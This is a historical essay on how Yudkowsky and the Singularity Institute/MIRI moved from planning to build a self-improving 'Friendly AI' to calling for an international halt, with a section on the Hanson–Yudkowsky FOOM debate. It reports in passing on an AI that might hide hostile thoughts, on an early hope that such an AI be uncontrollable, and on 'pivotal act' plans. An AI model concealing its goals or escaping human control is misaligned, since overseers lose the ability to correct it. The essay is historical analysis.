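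The industry would start with a mundane AI that helped programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. Yudkowsky believed that half of capital spending in the United States went on information technology, so even a moderate saving would attract companies. Their programmers would improve the shared code, which would make the AI more useful and attract more companies. The institute would pay for the first prototype and, years later, for running the final program on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky estimated that the institute needed about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. The money would pay for two developers, including himself.

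By September 2000, the date Timelines gives for the change, he had dropped this approach in favour of a private team. The institute no longer planned to work in the open, and an AI industry might not be needed.

In January, Yudkowsky had argued that a small group working alone would run out of resources. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, and cited no program that had performed better than expected. He had set out this understanding that May in a new version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

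The new method also gave more power to fewer people. In an open project, outsiders would have seen the code and could have built their own versions. A private team would decide alone how to design the AI and when to run it. Yudkowsky had already moved in this direction before he published the *Plan*. He had wanted to run the final program on computers all over the Internet, but gave up the idea mainly because it would be too tempting a target for regulators and protesters.

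After the change, the institute's purpose was to build the AI, or "to directly implement the Singularity", as Yudkowsky put it in the April 2001 announcement. He defended the approach two months later in *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that the best way to influence which technology comes first is nearly always to speed up the one you prefer. A ban has little effect until its supporters have enough political power to pass it, whereas anyone can start helping a project immediately.

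### Whether intelligence brings morality

MIRI now explains the founding differently, without mentioning nanotechnology. According to its strategy statement (MIRI, 2024), the founders hurried to build an AI that would surpass people because they assumed that "greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality". When Yudkowsky looked into the alignment problem, he concluded that he had been "completely wrong" about this, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

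The assumption is visible in what Yudkowsky wrote before the institute existed. In the *Plan* he said that people could not afford to be "picky" about what kind of Singularity they got, and doubted that it mattered whether an adult mind had started out as a human baby or a baby AI. He told den Otter he hoped that none of the final stages of a self-improving AI would be "dumb enough to be controllable". He worried that people would misuse an AI they could control, but an AI that nobody can control is good only if it will behave well by itself.

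Documents from 2001 are harder to reconcile with MIRI's account. In the April announcement, Yudkowsky listed Friendly AI among the subjects the institute was already studying, and defined it as "goal architectures for benevolence". The purpose stated on the tax form for 2000 also includes the word "Friendly", but charities file the form after the year it covers, so the wording may date from 2001 rather than from the founding.

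By June 2001 Yudkowsky had rejected the idea that every superintelligence would be good. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that most forms of unfriendly AI would mean sudden extinction, and noted that Bostrom had ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among eleven possible disasters of that kind. He told designers to plan for an AI that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, that could probably hide hostile thoughts, and whose programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors.

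He also described particular safeguards, including a counter for the changes that an AI makes to itself. After 50,000 changes that no programmer has checked, the AI stops improving itself and calls for help. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. A separate mechanism in the code forces a shutdown at 51,050 in case the AI has not done so. He would have had no reason to design this if he had been sure that an AI would become more moral as it became more intelligent.

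MIRI's account therefore fits the *Plan* and may fit the founding, but Yudkowsky had dropped the simplest form of the assumption at least eighteen months before 2003. He remained optimistic in a milder way. In 2001 he expected that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI. He also expected that a friendly AI, as it matured, would test and correct any mistaken beliefs its programmers had passed on. He thought that people abuse power because they evolved a tendency to, and that an AI would have no such tendency unless somebody put it there. He was therefore content for a Transition Guide to become superintelligent as fast as it could and to gain as much physical power as possible.

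In its simple form, the assumption rules out a superintelligence that understands people well and kills them anyway. It doesn't rule out people misusing an AI that is still weak enough to control, or an immature AI doing damage by accident, so someone could hold it and still want some safeguards. The 2001 version is more demanding, because programmers have to design the AI to want to be good. After that, the AI can use its intelligence to find and repair most of their mistakes. On this view, a careful and well-meaning team is unlikely to fail just because the problem is too hard.

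Yudkowsky gave his own account of the change, mainly in autobiographical essays published in 2008. Garfinkel, working from memory and a quick second look, describes this writing as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to become extremely concerned about misaligned AI. On Garfinkel's reading, Yudkowsky mainly faulted his old plans for ignoring how difficult and important alignment is. *Creating Friendly AI* had already made the importance clear, so after June 2001 Yudkowsky mostly had to learn how difficult alignment is.

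### Why the case for haste did not depend on it

The belief about morality was only one of Yudkowsky's reasons to hurry. If survival is all that matters and an AI can be ready in time, building one in a hurry is the better choice whenever it is less likely to destroy humanity than nanotechnology would be if no AI arrived first. Someone who believes that intelligence brings morality will think the risk from AI is close to zero, so even a modest threat from nanotechnology is reason enough to build. Even a very dangerous AI is worth building for someone who is almost sure that nanotechnology will otherwise destroy the world.

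Yudkowsky reasoned this way in *Creating Friendly AI*. He complained that people who find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable may prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk to definitely facing a 20% risk, because the first option seems to offer a chance of escaping altogether. Its overall risk, however, is 85.5%. He used the comparison to introduce his argument for developing Friendly AI first, but did not say that the figures were his estimates for nanotechnology and AI.

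Yudkowsky also argued for haste because faster computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI. Raw computing power makes up for what the designers don't understand, but it doesn't make an AI correspondingly easier to make friendly. While computing power is scarce, only the most brilliant researchers can build an AI, and Yudkowsky hoped they would also be able to make it friendly. Once computing power is abundant, "any good hacker" might build one, or somebody might create one by accident. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. This argument did not depend on nanotechnology or on intelligent minds being naturally good.

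Yudkowsky concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was soon after computers became fast enough. Even the pauses to check the AI had to be short, so that a less careful project could not overtake it. The weak point is the hope that the first people able to build an AI would also take the most care over its goals. He offered little evidence for this beyond the idea that both tasks require intelligence. But a person could accept this argument and still believe that most superintelligences would be deadly, so he could give up his belief about morality without giving up the plan to build the AI.

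## How long the aim to build lasted after 2003

Yudkowsky kept the plan to build AI first for years after he gave up the belief. According to Timelines, he told the SL4 list on 30 April 2003 that the institute still needed an executive director and bright programmers, and he was planning a book on rationality to attract talented people. This was around the time when MIRI says it turned to the alignment problem. That year the institute also cancelled Flare, a programming language it had been developing since July 2001 to help create a superhuman AI.

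His reason for building had changed. In 2000 he wanted a superhuman AI to protect people from nanotechnology. Once he believed that a badly designed AI would probably kill everyone, he wanted a Friendly AI to protect people from other AIs. If somebody is going to build a superhuman AI anyway, and nobody can stop them or make their system safe, the only protection is to build a safe one before they finish. On those assumptions, the case for building first gets stronger as other people's AIs look more dangerous, as long as one's own team is less likely to fail than the others.

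Someone who rejects one of the assumptions will reach a different conclusion about who should build the AI. There are at least four possible conclusions:

- "We will build it." This suits a group that can't stop other builders, doubts that they could make use of its safety work, and trusts itself more than anyone else.
- "A group like us should build it." This suits a group with the same doubts about ordinary AI projects, but which thinks that another careful team might be better placed to do the work.
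- "We will do the theory for whoever builds it." For this to work, the builders must be willing to listen, and it must be possible to apply the theory to the kind of system they are building.
- "Nobody should build it." This makes sense if governments could enforce a ban, or if every team is so likely to fail that even a weak attempt at a ban is a better bet.

The institute has made all four claims at one time or another, and sometimes two of them in the same year.

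### The wording of the mission

The institute reworded its mission several times after 2006. Timelines quotes most of the versions in the table below. The August 2011 wording comes from the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), and the last comes from a later profile, the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

| Period | Mission | Who would build the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The institute |
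| From May 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | The institute, on the natural reading |
| 2010 to 2012 | "develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Not specified |
| August 2011 | "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society" | Not specified |
| From early 2013 | "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals", as the last of four purposes | The institute, if necessary |
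| Later | "develop formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems" | Not specified |

"Create" meant that the institute would build the AI itself, as Yudkowsky (2001) had announced. The 2007 version replaced "Friendly" with "safe, stable" but still had the institute developing the AI.

The institute's activities at the time fit this reading only loosely. In September 2007 it made the AI researcher Ben Goertzel its director of research. The following July it helped to found OpenCog, Goertzel's project to build a general AI, and Google paid for eleven interns to work on it that summer. So five years after turning to alignment, the institute was supporting people who wrote AI code. However, OpenCog is poor evidence about the Friendly AI Yudkowsky meant to build, because it was based on Goertzel's ideas and was open source, while Yudkowsky had favoured a private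 team since September 2000.

The 2010 version was the first to mention theory. Its wording is equally consistent with a decision to leave building AI to others and a plan to finish the theory before building anything. The word "particulars" could include a detailed design. The institute also widened its mission that year to include fostering a research community and improving humanity's chances of surviving future technologies in general.

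### The plan and the video of 2011

The *Strategic Plan* contains no proposal to build an AI. Its three core strategies are to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, attract people and money, and run the organisation better. The institute also said that if its fundraising grew by $500,000, it would hire two more full-time researchers, offer prizes for solving important problems, and run a two-week summer programme for young people who had done well in mathematics and computing competitions.

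Yudkowsky gave a different impression in a video posted the same year. He said his job as a research fellow was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He said the founders had started the institute on the theory that there would be no Friendly AI unless somebody built it: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The institute also wanted to draw attention to the problem and encourage others to work on it, but he presented these aims as additions to its central task.

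This is the plainest statement of "we will build it" from after 2003, although the recording may be older than the posting. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the *Strategic Plan*, whose top priorities were for 2011 and 2012. In Yudkowsky's account, the institute had to solve the theory before it could build anything, so its short-term plans would focus on theory whether or not it meant to build an AI eventually.

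### The compromise in the 2013 bylaws

In early 2013, MIRI changed its bylaws to state that its purpose was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. It would do this through research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", implementing such an intelligence itself.

In a footnote to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (June 2013), Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since November 2011, described the wording as a compromise between himself and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI in particular creating Friendly AI, "or at least, a functional equivalent". Muehlhauser was less confident that MIRI should try. He hoped it would never have to, but he wanted to stay open to the possibility that building it would be wisest as the first AI drew nearer.

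Muehlhauser also noted that few people thought a non-profit research organisation had much chance of building AI first. But he feared that powerful people would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away. By then it would be especially hard to develop the mathematics of Friendly AI in time, and humanity would have to gamble on machines it had little reason to trust.

The footnote is strong evidence about both men's views. Muehlhauser had negotiated the wording a few months earlier, and he thanked Yudkowsky for feedback on the essay, so Yudkowsky probably saw how it described his position. It shows that Muehlhauser, the executive director, regarded building as a last resort, while Yudkowsky, the co-founder, still expected MIRI, or something very like it, to do it. The bylaws satisfied both of them because "as necessary" doesn't specify who decides when building is necessary, or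 on what grounds.

In the essay itself, Muehlhauser wrote about how valuable it would be for humanity in general to create Friendly AI. He argued that nearly all of our influence on the far future may pass through our influence on superintelligence. He thought the most doubtful step was the claim that Friendly AI research is the best way to exert that influence, and he listed alternatives such as research on strategy and better technological forecasting. In *Greetings from the Executive Director*, a letter to donors the following month, Muehlhauser (2013) gave Friendly AI research as his example of MIRI's direct work. Both texts come closest to the position "we will do the theory for whoever builds it".

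### Would a small team know when to stop?

That summer, people on LessWrong were discussing the possibility that MIRI or a similar group would build the AI. The researcher Carl Shulman had argued that a small team is useful partly because it can abandon a design it can't show to be safe. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, a 2013 post addressed mainly to Yudkowsky, questioned whether any team could meet the standard of proof this would require. It argued that the design of a Friendly AI would make many philosophical assumptions permanent features of the world, but philosophers have fully settled almost none of their significant problems.

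The writer feared that Yudkowsky would solve the problems incorrectly and think his solutions were correct, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. This is a serious objection to Shulman's argument, because a team that is wrongly confident in its design has no reason to use its power to stop.

Yudkowsky replied that the answers to such problems should fit on a page once people have cleared up their confusions. He thought most philosophers worked in a completely different way from him, so he did not count their failures as evidence about his own chances. Another commenter doubted that a team would have to solve these problems. The commenter suggested that it could build an AI that pursues whatever people would want if they thought for longer, and leave the deeper questions until later.

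### The October 2013 conversation

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy on 27 October 2013 with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and now head of the AI company Anthropic. The published transcript (MIRI 2014) is edited and partly paraphrased, so it is a better guide to the speakers' positions than to their exact words.

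Yudkowsky began by saying that MIRI's mission was to "just go do it", because civilisation was not dealing with AI friendliness and he didn't expect that to change. He had never had much hope of giving "a random AGI project 30 years from now" that was about to destroy the world results that would make its AI safe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) He thought the AI had to come from a project far more concerned about safety than any he could see, though not necessarily from "MIRI's basement".

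He was therefore arguing that a group like his should build the AI itself, rather than only supply the theory to whoever built it. His main reason was technical. He thought designers who started with a Friendly architecture could work out which parts needed strict rules and which could use any method that worked. If they started with a powerful system made of arbitrary parts, he knew of no way to add friendliness afterwards. He worried most about the parts of the system that change its own code, where one mistake could permanently alter its goals.

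Yudkowsky estimated that specifying the goals would be 10% of the work. The other 90% would be getting the rest of the AI right, so that the goals kept working as it improved itself. If that is correct, a group that does all the safety work ends up designing most of the AI, and separate organisations for the theory and the building make little sense.

Steinhardt thought there was more of a sliding scale. He argued that people can add safety later in a system's development if they do more of the technical work in advance. Building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but requires persuading the builders much earlier. If he was right, MIRI could develop theory for other people's systems without being close to the team that built them.

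The participants also disagreed about whether outsiders could help with the theory. According to the summary MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Steinhardt and Amodei thought academics could start from a description of a problem in plain English. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would first have to make each problem so precise that it was already 50% or 80% solved.

Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, or about producing research that anyone could use. Even he, a critic who had been questioning the institute's staff about their strategy since February 2011, found its intentions unclear.

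The idea that nobody should build AI came up only as a hypothetical. Yudkowsky had said that an AI that only answered questions and had no goals of its own might take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser remarked that many approaches would become available if they could "convince the whole world to stop building AI" and develop it in the slowest and safest way.

### From steering the future to a single task

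For most of this period, Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that would steer the whole future. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he proposed an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then acts on the result. People later called an AI with this kind of independent, open-ended role a "sovereign".

Yudkowsky was already describing something more cautious in the 2013 conversation. He imagined designers who knew roughly what the ideal AI looked like but didn't trust themselves to get it right the first time, so they weakened the design and had people supervise it. He thought they should use whatever power this AI gave them to get out of that in-between state, not to "immediately go off and optimize the galaxy".

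This became the main plan between about 2015 and 2017. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote about a "task AGI", an AI that carries out particular jobs for its operators. They also wrote about using it for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop somebody else's AI from destroying the world. One example was uploading human minds and running them at high speed so that they could solve the remaining problems sooner. Another was preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, at least for a while.

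In a fundraising post of November 2017, MIRI reached this plan by working backwards from a good long-term future. It argued that humanity needs a stable period to think before it can choose such a future wisely, and that this period can't begin until new AI projects no longer threaten extinction. Ending that threat will probably take some powerful new technology, which a limited AI could help to develop. MIRI concluded that somebody should build an aligned AI just capable enough to help develop that technology.

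This plan greatly reduces what the designers have to get right. They no longer need to specify what is good for humanity for all time, and if the task succeeds, people can make the remaining decisions later and correct their mistakes. But an AI powerful enough to stop every dangerous project in the world could do enormous harm if its design is flawed. Whoever gives it orders could also misuse it, or use it against the wishes of every government.

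The argument has the same form as Yudkowsky's 2000 case for a seed AI, except that the danger is other people's AI instead of nanotechnology. The 2017 plan described the qualities a suitable project would need, including tight security, a commitment to the common good and a thorough understanding of how its system works internally, but it did not commit MIRI to building the AI. The plan was for a group like MIRI to build it, and these qualities were some of the ways the group would resemble MIRI.

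MIRI publicly described its work in these years as theoretical. Its new executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in June 2015, that MIRI "focuses on studying technical problems of long-term AI safety". The mission to develop "formal tools" also refers to making AI systems safer "when they are developed", without specifying who would develop them. Any careful team would need such theory, so these descriptions are compatible with the 2017 plan.

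### The undisclosed research

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new line of alignment research that involved much more engineering. The following year it decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. It did this partly because ideas for making AI easier to align might also help people make it more powerful.

Private results can help only MIRI itself or builders MIRI chooses to tell, so the policy of keeping them private fits "a group like us should build it" better than it fits producing theory for "whoever builds it". But the policy is far from enough to show that MIRI was preparing to build an AI. MIRI described the engineering as a way to test ideas in working software, and it could have published the results later, once it thought that was safe.

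In December 2020 Soares announced that this research had "largely failed" (MIRI quotes the passage in its 2024 strategy statement). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main effort. He was giving up on a way to make AI safe, and any group that wanted to build a safe AI would have needed one. MIRI had no substitute and spent the next two years looking for one. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could not see "a way out through hard work alone".

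### The turn to a halt

In 2000 Yudkowsky advised supporters to evade any law against AI, but since 2023 MIRI's first objective has been an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments won't agree to this yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

He has also reversed the *Plan*'s preference for building AI over enhancing human intelligence. According to MIRI's 2024 statement, he and Soares now think humans should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would rather people enhance human intelligence, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

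MIRI wants the halt on developing superintelligence to last until people understand the problem far better and can keep the systems out of malicious or careless hands. It would still consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. Not all of its staff agree with the emphasis on policy. Lisa Thiergart added a dissent to the statement, arguing that research, including work on safety standards, is what MIRI does best in the longer term.

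The case for a halt rests partly on the weakness of the alternatives. MIRI wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some MIRI staff expected, which left less time for research.

The other part of the case is that the public was more receptive than MIRI had expected. In 2013 a LessWrong post called *MIRI strategy* urged MIRI to write something that would persuade large numbers of people. The writer thought such a small organisation would find it hard to be the first to create an AI. Muehlhauser replied that MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet and that "it accomplished nothing". He guessed that 1,000 pamphlets about wells in Africa would move about five people to useful action, and that it would take 100,000 about self-improving AI to do the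 same.

Yudkowsky shared this pessimism. In the October 2013 conversation, Karnofsky and Amodei told him that it was relatively easy to get people to support safety, and he said it was hard. Ten years later, MIRI was surprised by how sensibly many non-specialists reacted to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide ban on large training runs. This doesn't prove that mass persuasion would have worked in 2013, because by then ChatGPT had let millions of people see for themselves what AI could do.

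### Dating the end of the aim

No document marks the end of the institute's intention to build an AI, but the intention clearly survived the turn to alignment. If Yudkowsky recorded the video in the year it was posted, he was still saying "we will build it" in 2011. MIRI wrote the possibility into its bylaws in 2013. In October of that year, Yudkowsky was willing to let another project do the work if it was careful enough, and the 2017 plan was for a project of that kind. A global halt would prevent anyone, including MIRI, from building an AI.

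The later statements commit MIRI to more or less depending on what "functional equivalent" means. It might mean a team of MIRI's own researchers under another name, or more broadly any company that had adopted MIRI's standards. On the broader reading, the claim is close to a plan to do theory for others. Neither Muehlhauser's footnote nor the 2017 plan makes clear which meaning was intended, and people who knew MIRI well were still arguing in 2025 about whether it had ever meant to build such an AI.

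It is also unclear how much the aim guided the institute's work. By MIRI's own account, it spent about 2006 to 2012 mainly building communities concerned with rationality and the survival of humanity. This may have been preparation for building AI, since Yudkowsky had wanted the rationality book to attract talent to the institute. But for most of that time the institute had no finished design for his Friendly AI and no team of programmers working on it, so its activities would have looked much the same if it had only hoped that somebody would build one.

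The purpose stated on MIRI's tax form for 2024 matches the opening of the 2013 wording but leaves out the clause about implementing an AI. MIRI may have dropped the clause, although a charity can shorten its purpose on a tax form without amending its bylaws.

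## The assumption that AI would be written by hand

Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write the first superhuman AI, whichever team built it. He rejected the idea that a mind needs only "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", or a few principles and a lot of knowledge. In the *Plan*, he blamed this idea on the field's early days, when projects were small and computers were very weak, so researchers adopted theories of thinking that promised success with what they had.

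He expected his own AI to learn a great deal from experience. But people would first have to design the many parts that did the learning.

### The Aicore design

The *Plan* describes a series of AIs called Aicore. The first was to be a simplified version of Elisson, the seed AI that Yudkowsky had designed on paper in *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He recalled in *Singularity Analysis* that this document grew out of an answer to the philosopher Max More, who was sure that people would achieve human-level AI but doubted that it would lead straight to something drastically more intelligent. In September 1998 Yudkowsky posted a half-finished version with the subtitle "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" ("Power" meant a superintelligence). When he released a new version in May 2000, he announced, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

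An Aicore AI would consist of domain modules, or "domdules", each covering one subject. Every module would give the AI four abilities:

- Represent: data structures mirror the things in the subject.
- Notice: small pieces of code detect simple facts, such as similarities, sequences and likely causes.
- Understand: the AI connects these facts to its goals and its other modules.
- Invent: the AI starts with a goal and creates a design that achieves it.

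Suppose a company wanted an AI to analyse its cash flow. A programmer would write a module that represented the company's payments and noticed simple facts about them. Aicore would supply general skills such as planning and prediction, so an AI that could already look for anomalies would soon be able to do so in the accounts. Yudkowsky called the first version "crystalline", because programmers would write the noticing functions directly and anyone could see what each one meant.

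The most important module would deal with source code. People have a visual cortex, which picks out edges and shapes without conscious effort, but nothing similar for computer programs. Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* quotes Yudkowsky comparing a human programmer to a blind painter working one pixel at a time. He wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex" that would notice small features of code first and build up to larger ones. In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000) he insisted that the analogy with vision was exact.

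Hal Finney, who read the new version of the design, complained that it was unclear how powerful or intelligent the codic cortex was supposed to be. Billy Brown, another reader, answered that an AI without one would write code as people do, thinking consciously about every step and checking the results through very indirect interfaces.

Yudkowsky based this approach on Lenat's Eurisko, a program that combined general rules of thumb with a model of each subject it worked on, and could apply some of its reasoning to itself. He hoped the first Aicore would do better, but thought matching Eurisko would be enough for the early stages. After studying Lenat's papers, he concluded that designing a mind mainly takes the ability to "grit your teeth" and write every feature the program needs. He guessed that this was a programmer's talent, and looked for help from programmers and cognitive scientists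 rather than from academic AI.

The later design was more theoretical but still had many specialised parts. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) arranged them in five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A codic cortex, which is a sense for code, would belong to the second level.

### What became of Flare

Yudkowsky wanted to write the later versions of Aicore in a programming language called Flare. It would store programs and their data in XML, a text format that labels each item with tags. The Singularity Institute (2001) explained that programmers can easily add new tags to an item without damaging the existing data, so people or AIs could attach notes to any part of a program. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that Flare would let an AI "introspect and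 tinker" with its own source code.

In early 2000 he had more than half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design. He accused himself of "aggravated vaporware" for advertising software that didn't exist. He hoped to release a first version within a year of handing the project to another programmer, and to have one good enough for AI work within two years.

In July 2001 the Singularity Institute launched a project, led by the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, to develop a programming language called Flare. The institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) opened with the heading "Earth needs Flare" and claimed that people would use Flare to solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other language. The project's website lists a team of five, including Yudkowsky, but describes only a "current proposed design". The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. Tcler's Wiki, a site for users of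 another programming language, has a joke that Flare "never got any love from anyone", which is weak evidence about why it failed.

The failure matters because Yudkowsky had called the first version of Flare the easiest and most conventional project in the *Plan*. He thought a competent programmer could build it without him, and he wanted an early success to attract people to the harder work on AI. Work on Aicore could start in Python, an existing language, but he thought a seed AI would eventually need Flare.

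### From a compiler to a mind

Yudkowsky worked out the stages of the *Plan* backwards, starting from a finished seed AI. The main ones, in the order in which he expected them, were:

1. Early versions of Aicore help people write and debug software.
2. AIs around the world exchange what they have learned through a "Planetary AI Pool".
3. An AI becomes a self-optimizing compiler. A compiler turns the code that people write into instructions a machine can run. This AI could also work in the other direction, so it could read its own program in memory and rewrite it to run faster.
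4. The modules learn to connect with one another, and programmers document Aicore's code so that the AI can improve it.
5. People program computers by telling an AI what they want in ordinary language. Yudkowsky considered this stage optional.
6. Programmers build Elisson and explain every part of it to the AI, including the reasoning behind the design.
7. Elisson redesigns itself until it surpasses people.

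He did not think that an AI able to optimise its own code would necessarily become superintelligent. He expected it to make its existing design extremely efficient, perhaps with some new tricks, but still be unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. To become superintelligent, it would also need "a fundamental spark of creativity". The *Plan* says that Elisson's programmers will add this spark, which was supposed to turn a very good programming tool into a mind, but doesn't explain how.

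He expected an AI that came close to human intelligence to pass people quickly rather than stop at roughly their level. He joked that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals were, so human-level intelligence should bring a sharp jump in programming ability.

He thought Aicore would take about four years to attract a substantial number of users, which left six years for everything else if the institute was to meet its 2010 target.

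### What followed from the assumption

If programmers write an AI's goals, they can try to write good ones, so Yudkowsky could treat benevolence as a matter of design in *Creating Friendly AI*. The *Plan* likewise called for a safe and fairly complete goal system by the fourth stage, in case the AI took off earlier than expected.

The assumption also made insight look more important than computing power. If nobody knows how to write a mind, buying more computers won't help much, but a few people with the right ideas could overtake everyone. In his later debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights separated existing AI from superhuman AI. He guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps one from 1996.

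He thought computing power would help. In the *Plan*, he discussed software that keeps improving as people run it on better hardware, using IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example, and he expected AI to benefit even more. His fallback plan for nanocomputers also relied on brute force, but someone would still have to write the program.

In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought that writing a mind by hand would take a whole industry. His later plan for a small private team to build AI first made sense only if people could write a small part of the mind and the AI could write the rest. The institute still thought this way for some years after it turned to alignment. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, the institute was seeking money on its website in 2006 to create self-improving AI. In 2011 Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully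 Programmed Intelligence Explosion".

### The debate with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate in blog posts in late 2008 and debated in person in 2011. MIRI published the posts and a transcript of the in-person debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind within weeks or hours. Whether this could happen in one place depended largely on what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mainly architecture, the basic design of a mind's thinking, while Hanson thought it was mainly accumulated knowledge and skills, which he called content.

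Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to make better tools, the same feedback loop that a seed AI relies on. He had the key ideas long before others, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a useful tool also needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

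Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had improved people's tools without changing their brains, whereas a seed AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. He argued that such algorithms matter more than computing power, because human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people can do vastly more than chimpanzees.

In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody worries that a genius will discover a deep theory of cities and use it to build one that takes over the world, because cities work well when people get many details right. Hanson thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody could know enough to redesign one from scratch.

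Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about Cyc, a project in which Lenat's team was entering facts about the world by hand so that a computer could reason with them. Lenat had started Cyc after Eurisko, having concluded that AI learned slowly mainly because it knew too little. Hanson found this conclusion reasonable and pointed out that Lenat had also built Eurisko, the AI Yudkowsky most admired. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He compared hand-entered knowledge to "a tape recorder playing back human words", and suggested replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol to see what it could still do. Hanson replied that people would also lose the ability to converse if someone replaced all their words.

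Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought programmers could usefully write a large part of a mind by hand. Hanson was willing to let them write its knowledge, and Yudkowsky wanted them to write its algorithms.

### Attempts to score the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares their claims with what happened in the next fifteen years. For each question, the reviewer asked whether recent history would have been more surprising to someone who had believed Yudkowsky or someone who had believed Hanson.

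| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI programs or computer copies of human brains? | AI programs | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one AI work in others? | Usually not | Yes | Hanson |
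| Which matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power, along with content | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Much less than people think | Yes | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few large insights? | Yes | No, mostly from many small ones | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson |

The reviewer gave Hanson a slight lead overall, mainly because of computing power. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and nearly every advance depended on this growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts more weight on Hanson's expectation that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has progressed much faster than uploading, which makes his position less relevant than it was in 2008.

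In the *Plan*, in 2000, Yudkowsky expected AIs to use the Planetary AI Pool to exchange what they had learned. By 2008 he thought this would be difficult even for AIs built by the same programmers on the same architecture. The reviewer pointed out that developers now routinely reuse parts of one network in another, and can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their parameters, the numbers that determine what a network does. But several commenters thought Yudkowsky was closer to the truth. Averaging usually requires networks that shared the start of their training, and companies mostly train new models from scratch instead of adding to old ones.

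Commenters also defended him on computing power. One argued that researchers in 2008 could have made a lot of progress on their own machines with the following decade's papers. Another noted that running a language model takes far less computing power than training it, so a laptop can run a small one. This distinction exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's argument from brain size. A chimpanzee's brain and a human's may need similar amounts of computing power to run, but that doesn't show how much is needed to find the better design, a search that took evolution hundreds of millions of years. The reviewer replied that a small model that cannot keep learning is still far from a human-level mind on a 2008 computer.

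Yudkowsky believes that his predictions were more accurate than Hanson's. He has argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler architecture and could do more kinds of things than even he had expected, while Hanson had expected developers to train separate systems for separate subjects. One commenter agreed that Hanson's view implied a lot of custom engineering for each skill. The reviewer searched the debate and found Yudkowsky predicting that human-level AI would be general, but found no clear prediction that its design would be simple. In the *Plan* he had predicted a complex one, although he could have changed his mind by 2008.

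### How developers make AI now

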